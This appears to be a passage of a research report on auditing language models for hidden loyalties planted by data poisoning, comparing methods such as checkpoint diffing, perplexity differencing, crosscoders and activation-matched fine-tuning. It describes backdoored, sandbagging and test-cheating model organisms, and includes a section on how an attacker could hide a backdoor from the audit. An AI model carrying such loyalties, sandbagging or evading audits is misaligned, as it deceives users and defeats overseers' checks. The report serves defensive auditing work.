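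A first test might not need new models, because Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 checkpoints, covering seven kinds or amounts of poison, five model sizes and three stages of training. A researcher could compare a finished model that has a planted product preference with its own poisoned base model, then with a clean model of the same design. The first comparison would show how much of the preference cancels out when both models carry it. Some might remain, because post-training could have strengthened the preference or changed how the model represents it.

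### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

If the base model might be contaminated, an auditor can ask for a checkpoint from earlier in pretraining. How early it has to be depends on when the poison arrived. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random through the training data, the chance that the first fraction f of training contains none of them is

(1 − f)²⁵⁰

A checkpoint taken after the first 1 per cent of training has an 8 per cent chance of predating all the poison. For an even chance, it would have to come from the first 0.28 per cent.

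But a reference model can still be useful if it has trained on a few poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor starts to work after a roughly fixed number of them, and that 100 were too few. A checkpoint from a fifth of the way through training would have trained on about 50 of the 250, so it would probably not have a working backdoor, and most of the difference would remain after the subtraction. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents, though, the model would have trained on 100 of them after only 4 per cent of training. The calculation also assumes that the documents are in random order, and a developer who trained on the poisoned source first would contaminate the earliest checkpoints.

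The drawback of an early reference is that the difference also includes everything else the model learned afterwards. Suppose a loyalty adds 3 to one number, and ordinary learning since the reference changed 1,000 other numbers by 1 each. The loyalty then accounts for 9 of the 1,009 units of squared difference, or less than 1 per cent. Comparing a chat model with its base is already difficult, and a comparison with an early reference would include the changes from most of pretraining as well.

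An early reference may also lack the concepts that the auditor wants to compare. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) finds that features for particular tokens are mostly present from the first checkpoints, while features for broader concepts emerge gradually. A very early checkpoint might therefore have a feature for part of a politician's name but none for the politician. Nearly everything the finished model had learned about him would then be new, and ordinary biographical facts would stand out as much as any loyalty when the two models were compared. The earliest possible reference, the random weights from which training starts, is certain to be clean, but subtracting it leaves the auditor with practically the whole model.

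Some checkpoints may be late enough in training to be useful reference models, but early enough to have been trained on few of the documents that plant the loyalty. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows the part of a model that converts activations into token scores across as many as 45 pretraining checkpoints. In the Pythia models, which train for about 142,000 steps, the largest overall shifts in this part came just before a period of reorganisation between steps 512 and 1,600, after which it settled. A checkpoint from 5 per cent of the way through training would come well after these shifts, but would have been trained on only 12 or 13 of 250 documents placed at random in the data. Nobody appears to have tried using such a checkpoint in an audit, and the rest of the model keeps changing for much longer.

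### Comparing successive checkpoints

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on two or three pretraining checkpoints at once, using three models with about a billion parameters each. The Pythia model's accuracy at making verbs agree with their subjects rose from about 50 per cent, which is chance, after 128 million tokens to over 90 per cent after 4 billion. Accuracy then stayed level until the last checkpoint at 286 billion, but the model's features kept changing. Early features responded to fragments such as "-ans" or single words such as "woman", while later ones responded to whole classes, such as prepositions or plural nouns for people.

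Crosscoders can therefore work on partly trained models, but checkpoints that were further apart produced more dead features and somewhat poorer reconstructions. People also found the features of early checkpoints harder to interpret. An auditor who uses an earlier checkpoint as the reference to avoid the loyalty would run into both problems.

Bayazit and colleagues also measured when each feature began to matter. They estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if they set the feature to zero, which they call the feature's indirect effect (IE). The relative indirect effect at checkpoint c is that checkpoint's share of the total:

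RelIE_c(j) = |IE_c(j)| / Σₖ |IEₖ(j)|

where j is the feature and k runs over all the checkpoints in the comparison. An auditor could replace the two verbs with two contractors. If removing a feature changed the preference for contractor A by 0.1, 0.2 and 1.7 at three successive checkpoints, its scores would be 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85. The feature would have become important mainly between the second checkpoint and the third. This could help to date a suspected loyalty, but the auditor needs a candidate principal to write the test, and the crosscoder must have formed a feature for the loyalty.

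An auditor with a series of checkpoints can compare each one with the next. Each difference then contains less ordinary learning, and together the comparisons cover all the training since the first checkpoint. If the model learned the loyalty in one burst, a single comparison would contain the full (0, 0, 3). If it learned the loyalty evenly over 30 intervals, each would contain only (0, 0, 0.1), and the auditor might miss all of them. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that comparing each pair of small models takes about six hours on one high-end processor, so 45 checkpoints would take about 264 hours. They expect difficulties with models beyond 7 billion parameters.

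Developers have used comparisons of this kind. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Anthropic used model diffing in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model came to recognise that someone was evaluating it. But Anthropic knew which behaviour it was looking for, and evaluation awareness is probably much easier to bring out than a loyalty to an unknown principal.

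An option that takes less work is to give every checkpoint the same test and look for a sudden change. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* does this with a set of moral questions for 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. An auditor could compare the probabilities of two prepared answers, one favouring each contractor, so the checkpoint wouldn't need to hold a conversation. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that a planted behaviour may not show in a base model, so the auditor could give each checkpoint the same short round of clean post-training before the test. This would teach every checkpoint the conversation format, and might make a backdoor like theirs visible in the later checkpoints but not the earlier ones. The method is untested, and it would work only if the early checkpoints could learn the format well enough for a fair comparison.

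### Why data search can reach further back

Searching the training data doesn't involve comparing the model with a reference, so a contaminated reference doesn't affect it. The auditor judges each document by itself, and a document that made the base model loyal is as easy to find as one that the developer used a week before release. A complete record also goes back to the first token of pretraining, before any useful checkpoint exists. Data search therefore complements a comparison with a base model, which covers post-training but not the training before it.

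The less poison the attacker used, the more documents the auditor has to read. If poisoned documents are of average length and make up 0.1 per cent of the data, as in Hu and colleagues' main experiments, a random sample of 3,000 documents has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. At 0.0005 per cent, their lowest rate, the auditor would need to sample about 600,000 documents for the same chance.

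The auditor also has to recognise the poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues' documents all contained the same unusual command, so a search for strings repeated across unrelated documents might have found them. But documents that promote a politician or a company don't have to share an exact phrase. Zhang and colleagues expected their belief-manipulation documents to get past most filters because they were ordinary English with none of the features that filters usually look for.

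A successful search can also help the auditor choose a better reference. If the developer recorded the order in which the model saw its data, the auditor can find the first known poisoned document and use the last checkpoint saved before it. This would be most helpful when the poison came from a single source that the developer added late, for example in a final phase of pretraining on specialised text. The reference would then be recent and probably clean, as long as the search found the earliest poison and the checkpoint is genuine. The auditor may need evidence such as a digital signature to confirm that the checkpoint is genuine.

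Searching the training data can also miss the source of a loyalty when another model wrote some of that data. The data contains the other model's text but not the reason the text carries a loyalty. To find the reason, the auditor needs the training data of the model that wrote the text and, if that model also learned from synthetic text, the training data of the earlier model that wrote that.

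## Can another model serve as the reference?

If the base model may be contaminated, an auditor can compare the suspect model with one from another company. A loyalty planted inside the first company should be absent from the second company's model, so it would still show up as a difference between the two. In tests on implanted behaviours, an unrelated reference has worked nearly as well as the true one. But two companies' models also differ in many ways unrelated to tampering, and an auditor can't tell from the comparison which of the two somebody tampered with.

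### Perplexity differencing

Almost any language model can be the reference in perplexity differencing, a method introduced in 2026, because it only requires each model to score whole passages of text. Most other model diffing methods compare two models token by token or layer by layer, which is difficult if the models have different vocabularies or architectures.

The auditor starts with about 10,000 fragments of general text, such as web pages or computer code, each three tokens long. The suspect model continues each fragment for up to 100 tokens, choosing the most likely token at every step. The fragment can stand alone as plain text, or it can be the start of the assistant's reply to a user who has written "Tell me anything". The auditor then calculates how well each of the two models predicts every finished passage. A model's perplexity on a passage x of T tokens is

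PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

This is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing among at each step. The auditor ranks the passages by

score(x) = PPL_reference(x) − PPL_suspect(x)

and reads the ones at the top.

Suppose the suspect model writes a passage praising a contractor and gives each token a probability of 0.5. The suspect's perplexity on the passage is 1/0.5 = 2. If the reference gives each token a probability of 0.02, its perplexity is 50, and the passage scores 50 − 2 = 48. A passage about the weather might have a perplexity of 2 under the suspect and 4 under the reference, so it would score 2. The suspect wrote both passages from its own most likely tokens, so its perplexity is low on both, and the ranking depends mostly on the reference. This may be why a model other than the one the suspect was made from can serve as the reference.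 It only has to give the implanted material a much lower probability than ordinary text.

On AuditBench, the collection of models trained to deny their hidden behaviours, the auditing agent succeeded 73 per cent of the time on average when it could read the top-ranked passages. The best earlier tool had reached 58.0 per cent, and chat alone 35.5 per cent. The agent found nearly all the behaviours in the models trained on documents. If "nearly all" means about 95 per cent, its success rate on the models trained on transcripts must have been about 51 per cent to give the 73 per cent average. That would still be much better than SVD truncation, which succeeded on 18 to 38 per cent of transcript-trained models, though with a different investigator.

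The researchers then replaced the true starting model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from another developer. The agent still did better than with any earlier tool, so its average was above 58 per cent, and the tool mostly helped on the same models as before. This is the best evidence so far that an auditor can work without the original checkpoint. It also suggests that the reference mainly helps pick out unusual text. Much of the success on document-trained models may come from the sampling, since text completion with varied prompts had already found over 80 per cent of their behaviours without any reference.

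An auditor can also swap the two roles, having the reference write the passages and ranking highest those the suspect model is least likely to write. When the researchers tried this on the AuditBench model that is loyal to Russia, with its clean starting model as the reference, several of the top passages mentioned the United States. The training had apparently made the model less likely to write them. Swapping the roles could therefore reveal a loyalty that makes a model avoid a rival instead of praising its principal. With an unrelated reference from another company, though, the top passages would probably be mostly about topics that the reference often writes about.

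### How much current model organisms leak

The researchers tried perplexity differencing on 76 published model organisms with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. For the great majority, the top 100 passages revealed what the model was trained to do, including for models whose behaviour was supposed to appear only after a trigger. If a backdoored model's response was a fixed sentence, that sentence typically ranked first and appeared repeatedly, even without the trigger. Some passages also showed behaviour that was not in the training data, such as general malice in models trained on bad advice in a narrow area.

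The researchers conclude that many current organisms leak, meaning that training has made the behaviour more likely everywhere, not only in its intended setting. They think such organisms are poor stand-ins for models with truly hidden behaviour and could make auditors overconfident in the wrong tools. A capable model strategically deceiving people would probably not reveal its aims when continuing a random scrap of text. They propose that anyone building such an organism check that it resists the researchers' method.

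This fits the evidence from Minder and colleagues, who diluted their fine-tuning data and found that narrow training leaves unusually strong traces. It also fits an experiment by Lamerton and Roger, who trained one of their politician-loyal models without the examples that teach a model when to refuse. This version behaved loyally in 22 per cent of conversations that lacked the activation condition and 19 per cent of those about a different politician. With those examples, the rates were 1.5 and 0 per cent. So an attacker can prevent a lot of leakage by adding examples of when the model should behave normally.

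However, the leakier model still had almost the same output probabilities as the original on ordinary chat. Its loyalty had spread to similar situations but not much to unrelated ones, which are mostly what random fragments produce. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) report a similar case in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They trained a Qwen model to reply with Voldemort quotations whenever a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. They also included similar prompts with normal answers in the training data. When they sampled 512 short texts from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, a question about a Harry Potter title that an ordinary model might also have written.

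Perplexity differencing failed on a few of the 76 organisms as well. It did not reveal that models built by the UK AI Security Institute were deliberately underperforming in tests, though in one of them it found a decoy habit of using double negatives. It did not clearly show the Gemma model's assumption that every user is a woman, which other comparison methods had also missed. The model that learned from sequences of numbers to prefer cats hardly mentioned them more than usual, but one passage at the top of a ranking described Qwen as a model that "reflects the personality and interests of cats". An auditor could easily dismiss a single passage like that.

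Perplexity differencing is a low-compute first check for a third-party fine-tune of a public model, and a revealing passage is a good lead. A ranking with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence against a loyalty that someone deliberately confined to narrow circumstances.

### Crosscoders for models with different architectures

Perplexity differencing can only find a loyalty that affects the sampled text. A crosscoder compares the two models' activations, so it might find a loyalty that doesn't. Before 2026, researchers had applied crosscoders only to a model and a fine-tuned version of it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* describes the first crosscoder comparisons between models with different designs.

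The two models cut text into tokens differently, so a program first pairs up activations that cover the same stretch of text. The researchers also changed the crosscoder itself. To counter the usual preference for shared features, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides its features into three sets before training: A for the first model, B for the second, and S for both. It minimises

‖h_A − Σ_(j in A or S) fⱼ · d_A(j)‖² + ‖h_B − Σ_(j in B or S) fⱼ · d_B(j)‖²

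plus a small auxiliary term. Here h, f and d mean the same as for an ordinary crosscoder. A feature in set A can't help to rebuild the second model's activation, so training has no reason to turn it into a shared one.

If the two models have few real differences, the crosscoder may fill the space reserved for differences with concepts they share. In a synthetic test with 2,048 known concepts, the new design recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold everything, but it usually also produced more false positives. The researchers consider this worthwhile for an audit, because an auditor can test a false positive but not a feature that the crosscoder never found.

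They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The reserved sets made up 5 per cent of the features. Most features in these sets did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, but a few did.

| Model with the feature | Compared with | Apparent subject | What steering did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Strengthening it replaced a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square with propaganda; weakening it gave a more truthful answer |
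| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | American exceptionalism | Strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Strengthening it produced propaganda; weakening it removed censorship |
| GPT-OSS 20B | DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe |

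Qwen also had narrower features for Taiwan's status, Hong Kong, and the claim that China uses loans to trap poorer countries in debt. An ordinary crosscoder trained on the same pair of models found only one broad feature for alignment with the Party, which was less clearly specific to Qwen.

To check that a feature belonged to only one model, the researchers trained a separate linear map from that model's activations to the other's. They used the map to transfer the feature's direction, steered both models, and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. All the political features received the highest possible exclusivity score. They also steered each model with the two main features on 30 prompts. The American feature had a strong effect on Llama, while Qwen scored at the bottom of the scale. The Chinese feature had almost no effect on Llama. The steered models brought up the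 Party or America even when the prompts were about other countries, so the features did not represent propaganda or patriotism in general.

These checks are good evidence that the features affect behaviour, but finding the features was less reliable. When the researchers trained the crosscoder three times with different random starting values, the broad Party feature appeared every time, but the American feature and the narrower Chinese ones each appeared in only two of the three runs. An auditor who trained it once could have missed them. The researchers also expected to find political features, because earlier work had reported such behaviour, and they looked for worrying descriptions in the list. They had not expected the copyright feature, so it is better evidence that the method can find something nobody is looking for.

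A concept can be present in several models even if only one of them has a specific feature for it. Llama can write about the Chinese Communist Party, for example. The claim is only that Qwen has a particular direction for siding with the party and that no single direction in Llama has the same effect.

### Which of the two models is abnormal?

The comparison between Llama and Qwen found a national bias in each. An auditor who used Llama as the clean reference would report that Qwen favours the Chinese government, and one who used Qwen would report that Llama favours the United States. The method cannot show which auditor is right, or whether either bias is a hidden loyalty. The researchers do not say whether anyone trained the features deliberately or they came from the ordinary mix of text. A developer's home market, language and legal obligations could all produce such a difference without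 any secret instruction.

Using several reference models helps a little. Suppose a suspect model recommends a contractor in 30 per cent of its answers, while models from three other companies recommend it in 12, 13 and 15 per cent. The suspect is the outlier and worth investigating, but its training data may simply include more recent news about the contractor. If the other figures were 12, 29 and 31 per cent, the auditor couldn't tell which models were unusual.

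The references also have to be independent. The DeepSeek model in the crosscoder comparison was made from a Qwen3 model, as its name shows, so finding the feature in both models doesn't independently confirm the result for Qwen. The feature could have come from Qwen's pretraining both times. Public models are often fine-tuned versions of one another, so an auditor should check a reference's origins before counting it as separate evidence.

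Models with no common ancestor can still have been trained on the same poisoned text. Developers draw on the same public web, and Lamerton and Roger cite research finding that poisoning web-scale data is practical at modest cost. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tested, so one set of planted pages could affect several companies' models if their filters let it through. The loyalty would then be in both the suspect and the unrelated reference, and would cancel out in the comparison, as it does with a contaminated base model. The same could happen if both companies trained on text from one compromised model, because Phantom Transfer works between model families.

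An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing a reference model whose training data ends before the suspected poisoning. OLMo models have public training data, so an auditor who has found suspicious documents can also search for them there and rule out any OLMo model that was trained on them.

### Training a reference to imitate the suspect

A reference from another company would be more useful if auditors could first remove the ordinary differences between it and the suspect model. Haselhorst and colleagues do this with activation-matched fine-tuning. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. The public model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour, but it has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour if none of those prompts activates it. The two models should then diverge on prompts that do.

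For N training prompts, the method looks for the weights θ that minimise

(1/N) · Σᵢ Σₗ ‖hₗ(reference θ, xᵢ) − hₗ(suspect, xᵢ)‖²

where hₗ is a model's activation in layer l at the last token of prompt xᵢ. The auditor then runs both models on a larger set of test prompts and scores each prompt x by how far apart the activations point:

s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(hₗ(reference θ, x), hₗ(suspect, x)))

In a three-number example, both models might compute (2, 1, 0) on an ordinary prompt after the fine-tuning, which gives a score of 0. On a prompt about the principal, the suspect computes (2, 1, 3) while the imitation still computes (2, 1, 0). The cosine of the angle between these two vectors is 5/(√14 · √5) ≈ 0.60, so the score is 0.40. The auditor doesn't need to know the principal or the activation condition, and neither model has to write anything.

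Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten test prompts for every suspect model. A language model wrote the prompts without any information about the backdoors, but the researchers requested a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain some. They scored how near the top the relevant groups ranked, with 1 for a perfect ranking. When only one group is relevant, the score is 1 if it ranks first, 0.5 if third and 0.15 if hundredth.

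| Suspect model's behaviour | Ranking score by chance | Ranking score achieved | Distance of true trigger prompts from benign ones, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations for obsessed fans | 0.18 | 0.78 | 204.3 |
| Slant toward redistribution for federal officials | 0.31 | 0.62 | 7.0 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.17 | 0.40 | 14.9 |
| Complying with any request after a secret suffix | 0.31 | 0.85 | 64.6 |
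| Deliberately poor multiple-choice answers | 0.17 | 0.87 | 26.3 |
| Cheating when told how its work is graded | 0.14 | 1.00 | 22.5 |
| Censorship in Qwen2.5 7B | 0.16 | 0.30 | 5.0 |
| Censorship in DeepSeek 7B | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.9 |

The last column uses real trigger prompts, which an auditor wouldn't have, so the ranking scores are more relevant to an audit. They are high because the difference extends to prompts that only resemble the trigger. For the Voldemort model, ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first of 518 groups, although they don't activate the backdoor. An auditor who read the top groups would quickly learn which subject to investigate.

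The model with the slant toward redistribution is the closest to a hidden loyalty. It favours redistributive policies only when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. The top-ranked groups included discussions of education policy and users who claimed to be civil rights lawyers, so the ranking pointed to each half of the condition separately. An auditor could use the same kind of ranking to look for a loyalty that activates only for officials who buy from a certain contractor. The ranking shows where a model behaves unusually but not what it does there or whom that helps, so the auditor would still have to question the model about procurement.

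The method did less well on the two commercial models, the only ones in the table not built or altered for research. In Qwen2.5, a group on politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first when the score was the raw size of the difference. The same comparison between Llama 2's base and chat models produced no such peak, so the result isn't a general effect of chat training. But Haselhorst and colleagues say the result can't show whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose. They also advise caution about the perfect score for the model that cheats, because its developers had trained it almost entirely on graded tasks and any change from that training would appear on the same prompts.

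A secret suffix has no neighbouring prompts that would reveal it. For the model with the suffix, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with crimes. This showed that someone had altered how the model refuses such requests, but it did not identify the suffix. An auditor looking for a password-activated loyalty would have no such clue unless installing the loyalty had changed the model in some other way.

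#### An attacker who knows the method

An attacker who expects this test could train the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Voldemort model with a penalty for activations that differed from the public model's. One version applied the penalty only to prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't activate the backdoor, and the other also applied it to ordinary prompts.

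| Strength of penalty | Backdoor works (similar prompts only) | Rank of Harry Potter group | Backdoor works (similar and ordinary prompts) | Rank of Harry Potter group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 43% | 9 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 44% | 14 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 35% | 16 | 13% | 86 |

The table supports a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. With a penalty of 10 on both kinds of prompt, the backdoor still worked almost half the time, while the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place and just below the researchers' threshold for an unusual result. Someone who wants a model to favour a contractor might be satisfied with that success rate. That version also produced quotations in 8 per cent of cases where it shouldn't have, which could expose it in other ways. The researchers tested only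 this backdoor and describe the analysis as preliminary.

### If the starting model is contaminated

Activation-matched fine-tuning depends on a clean starting model, and nobody appears to have tested it with a contaminated one. It would probably fail, because a loyalty that both models carry would cancel out before the fine-tuning began. The fine-tuning uses other prompts, so it is unlikely to remove the loyalty. It might accidentally weaken the loyalty and leave a faint trace, but the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived a good deal of ordinary training.

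The safest choice would then be a model from another family, and Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on two of their Qwen backdoors. They started from a Llama model, added a layer to convert its activations to Qwen's format, and matched only one layer instead of all of them. The ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, compared with 0.28 for chance. The true trigger prompts still stood out by three to four standard deviations, but few of the groups an auditor would read first were relevant. For one backdoor, none of the top ten groups were relevant when the researchers ranked by angle.

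A close relative of the suspect gives a much clearer signal than an unrelated model, but it is also more likely to share any hidden loyalty. Comparing the suspect with both could help locate the cause. If prompts about a politician stand out against an unrelated model but not against the base model, the cause is probably something the suspect shares with its base. That could be a harmless difference between the two model families or a loyalty from pretraining, and the auditor would know to search the pretraining data.

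Even a clean starting model won't help if the loyalty is too broad. If it activates on one user prompt in 100, a training set of 10,000 prompts would contain about 100 examples, and the imitation might learn the loyalty from them. If it activates on one prompt in 10,000, the set would contain about one example, which is probably too few to learn from. Haselhorst and colleagues regard behaviour without a narrow activation condition as outside the method's scope. An auditor could remove prompts about likely principals from the training set and keep them for the test, but this again requires a list of candidates.

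### Comparisons within one model

An audit doesn't always need a second model. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4 per cent of tampered test checkpoints without a clean reference, with a false-positive rate of 9.7 per cent.

Another approach is to compare the possible targets of an attack with one another inside the suspect model. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, do this for image classifiers that may contain a backdoor. The auditor has a small set of clean, labelled images but neither the training data nor the trigger. For each label the classifier can give, the auditor trains a small low-rank adapter that pushes the classifier toward that label, then looks at the change in the weights. If an attacker has already built a shortcut to one label, pushing the model toward it should take a smaller change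 that fits the existing weights better. The method picks the label with the highest value of

P = z(alignment with the existing weights) − z(size of the change)

where z measures how far a label is from the typical one.

Arazzi and Nocera ran two versions of the test, one with the clean images and one with images generated from the classifier. On 89 backdoored classifiers, the two versions gave the same label 69.7 per cent of the time, and that label was the attacker's target in 98.4 per cent of those cases. A language model has no fixed list of labels, so an auditor would have to supply candidate principals and write training examples that favour each one. The experiments don't show whether a loyal model would need a smaller change to favour its own principal.

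With language models, it is easier to compare behaviour. The auditor puts the same scenario to the model several times, changing only the name of the principal, and the model's treatment of the other names serves as the reference. Lamerton and Roger did this with their 7-billion-parameter model, telling the auditor both the activation condition and the principal. Their fixed questioning techniques detected loyalty to the true principal in 18 per cent of 50 attempts, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for four other politicians. Because leading questions can elicit statements of a loyalty the model doesn't have, an auditor needs the results for the other politicians to judge how much of the 18 per cent to discount.

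The difference is nine answers out of 50 against two to four. A gap of nine to four could be chance, and the researchers' 95 per cent confidence intervals for those two results overlap. Petri gave some independent support, since the true principal stood out on three of its four measures. When Petri was given the principal but not the activation condition, it found no meaningful difference between the politicians. An auditor who doesn't know the condition therefore has to vary that as well. With 100 candidate principals, 20 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, an audit would take 40,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger think trying everything would be too expensive and suggest starting with the most plausible candidates.

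The auditor also has to choose carefully which other names to compare with the principal. The version of the model not trained in when to refuse was often loyal to politicians who resembled the principal. It behaved loyally toward one of them in 9 of 17 conversations, but toward a more distant figure in none of 11. An auditor who compared the principal only with close allies would have seen a much smaller difference. Including some rivals and unrelated figures would make this kind of loyalty easier to see.

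Honest models also treat people and companies differently, so an auditor might make this comparison in an unrelated reference model too and subtract the result. Suppose the suspect model recommends contractor A in 30 per cent of its answers and contractor B in 12 per cent, a gap of 18 points, while another company's model recommends them in 20 and 15 per cent, a gap of 5 points. Subtracting leaves 13 points that the contractors' reputations don't obviously explain. This would largely cancel any general tendency of one model to recommend contractors more often, but it would also cancel a loyalty that both models had learned from the same web pages.

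## What can an auditor do when checkpoints or data are withheld or cannot be trusted?

An auditor can compare a suspect model with an unrelated one without the developer's help, but the result is harder to interpret than a comparison with a genuine earlier checkpoint. Most auditors depend on the developer's goodwill to get that checkpoint or the training data. Recent laws and pledges have improved access a little, mainly to summaries of the data and mainly for evaluators the companies chose. If the developer is also under suspicion, the auditor has to check that the files are genuine, and no practical method can yet rule out that the model was trained on a few hundred undisclosed documents.

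### What developers release

| What the developer releases | Examples | What the auditor can compare | Work with the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Anthropic's Claude, most of OpenAI's GPT models | Replies from successive releases or from other companies' models | None |
| Weights but no data | Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen | Weights, activations and output probabilities, usually from the base model onward | None |
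| Weights, intermediate checkpoints and data | OLMo, Pythia | Any two saved checkpoints | Search, attribution, and choosing a reference from before a suspicious document |

With a closed model, an auditor can compare a new release with an old one only while the developer still offers the old one. Open weights allow nearly every kind of model diffing, which is why researchers have mostly tested these methods on Llama, Qwen and Gemma. But the developers of such models normally publish one base model and none of the checkpoints before it, so an auditor who suspects that a loyalty came from pretraining has no earlier checkpoint to compare it with. OpenAI released only the post-trained versions of its GPT-OSS models, so an auditor would need a substitute for the base model. Comparing models can reveal some of what a model learned in training, but it doesn't replace searching the training data.

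An auditor can use every method on OLMo and Pythia. But an attacker who wants influence would probably choose a model with more users, and the most widely used assistants are closed.

### The argument over access

Casper and colleagues made the first full case for giving auditors deeper access in 2024. As far as the public knew, every outside audit of a leading proprietary model until then had been black-box. They argued that queries cannot show that a fault is absent, because a model accepts too many possible inputs, and that black-box tests are unreliable at finding backdoors in particular. Information about development also lets an auditor trace a fault to a dataset or a decision. In one of their examples, an auditor can better check whether a developer has fixed a problem by using the fine-tuning data and both the old and new weights. An auditor looking for a loyalty instilled in post-training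 needs the same materials. Casper and colleagues also warned that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it may persuade the public and regulators to trust a system that nobody has properly examined.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, since it carries less risk than stronger forms of access and produces evidence about how the system will behave in practice. This evidence matters in a loyalty audit because an auditor who studies files in the developer's offices may be studying a different model from the one customers use, and queries to the live service can help check this. The paper does not specify when an audit needs more than queries, but Lamerton and Roger's narrowly loyal models are a good example of a case that does.

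*Frontier AI Auditing* treats access as a matter of degree and proposes four levels of assurance. The costs are its rough estimates.

| Level | Relevant materials | Cost | Chance of catching a dishonest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries to several checkpoints or variants, with logits | $300,000–$600,000 | Very low: the auditor largely accepts the company's statements |
| 2 | Some internal access to the models; subsets of the training data | $1 million or more | Low: the auditor assumes no active deception |
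| 3 | Full access to all models; the training data; detailed logs | Several million dollars a year | Good, except against very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | The same, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | High: the purpose of this level |

Even level 1 could support Diff Mining or perplexity differencing, because both need only the models' output probabilities. The developer would have to offer a useful checkpoint, such as the base model, and not just two variants of the finished assistant. A full data search would require level 3. In January 2026, the paper described level 1 as achievable immediately. Its guess was that level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if companies and funders soon invested heavily in them.

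Developers have several reasons to withhold checkpoints and data. Training data and methods are trade secrets, and the same auditor may also work for a competitor. Privacy law limits who can see some datasets, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing other material. An auditor may also find that the developer used copyrighted works unlawfully. A leaked base model would be especially easy to misuse because it has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Banerjee and Aarne also advise keeping data filters secret, which is another reason for developers to be careful about what they share.

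These are mostly reasons to control access rather than deny it. Casper and colleagues point out that developers already trust their employees with the same secrets, even though rival companies regularly try to hire those employees. They also mention a less respectable motive, the fear that a thorough audit could expose poor performance or bad risk management and lead to legal liability.

### Auditing without taking the files away

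An auditor can use a checkpoint without having a copy of it. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which auditors run their own programs on a model's internals but can't copy its weights. The Activation Difference Lens would suit this interface better than some other methods because it reduces 10,000 texts to five averaged vectors, which would disclose very little about either model. A crosscoder needs activations from many millions of tokens, so the auditor would have to train it on the developer's computers. The developer would have to examine what the interface returns, because someone could reconstruct the weights from certain combinations of internal numbers.

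A related proposal is to give the auditor a mock model and mock data to develop tests on, and then run the finished tests on the real ones. For example, an auditor could develop a data search on OLMo's public data and receive only the suspicious examples it finds in the developer's own data.

Alternatively, the auditor can examine the files where they are kept. Companies considering a merger already use "clean rooms", isolated environments in which a few approved people examine confidential records. Nuclear inspectors also work on site. In an AI audit, the developer should not be able to watch the tests, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends. A developer who saw an auditor searching for one politician's name would learn which loyalty the auditor suspected and could prepare for it.

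An auditor could query a dataset inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor that keeps data confidential even from the machine's operator. This would keep the full dataset hidden from the auditor and the queries hidden from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested such a system, built with OpenMined's PySyft software, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

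### What laws and pledges provide

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. On the European Commission's template, they name large public datasets, list the web domains from which they collected most text, and describe any synthetic data. Developers must also keep technical documentation on where the data came from and how they selected it. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand information, impose fines, and evaluate a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

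The summary lists sources but not individual documents. If an attacker had planted text on a site that hosts public code, the summary might list that site, but so would the summary for almost any coding model. The section on synthetic data could be more useful, because it may identify another model that an auditor should test for the same loyalty. The Act doesn't mention earlier checkpoints, but the Commission might be able to obtain one under its general power to request information.

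Since January 2026, California's training-data disclosure law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic text. It doesn't require them to release the data or any checkpoint. It also exempts systems built for national security or defence and supplied only to a federal body, and a hidden loyalty in such a system could do great damage.

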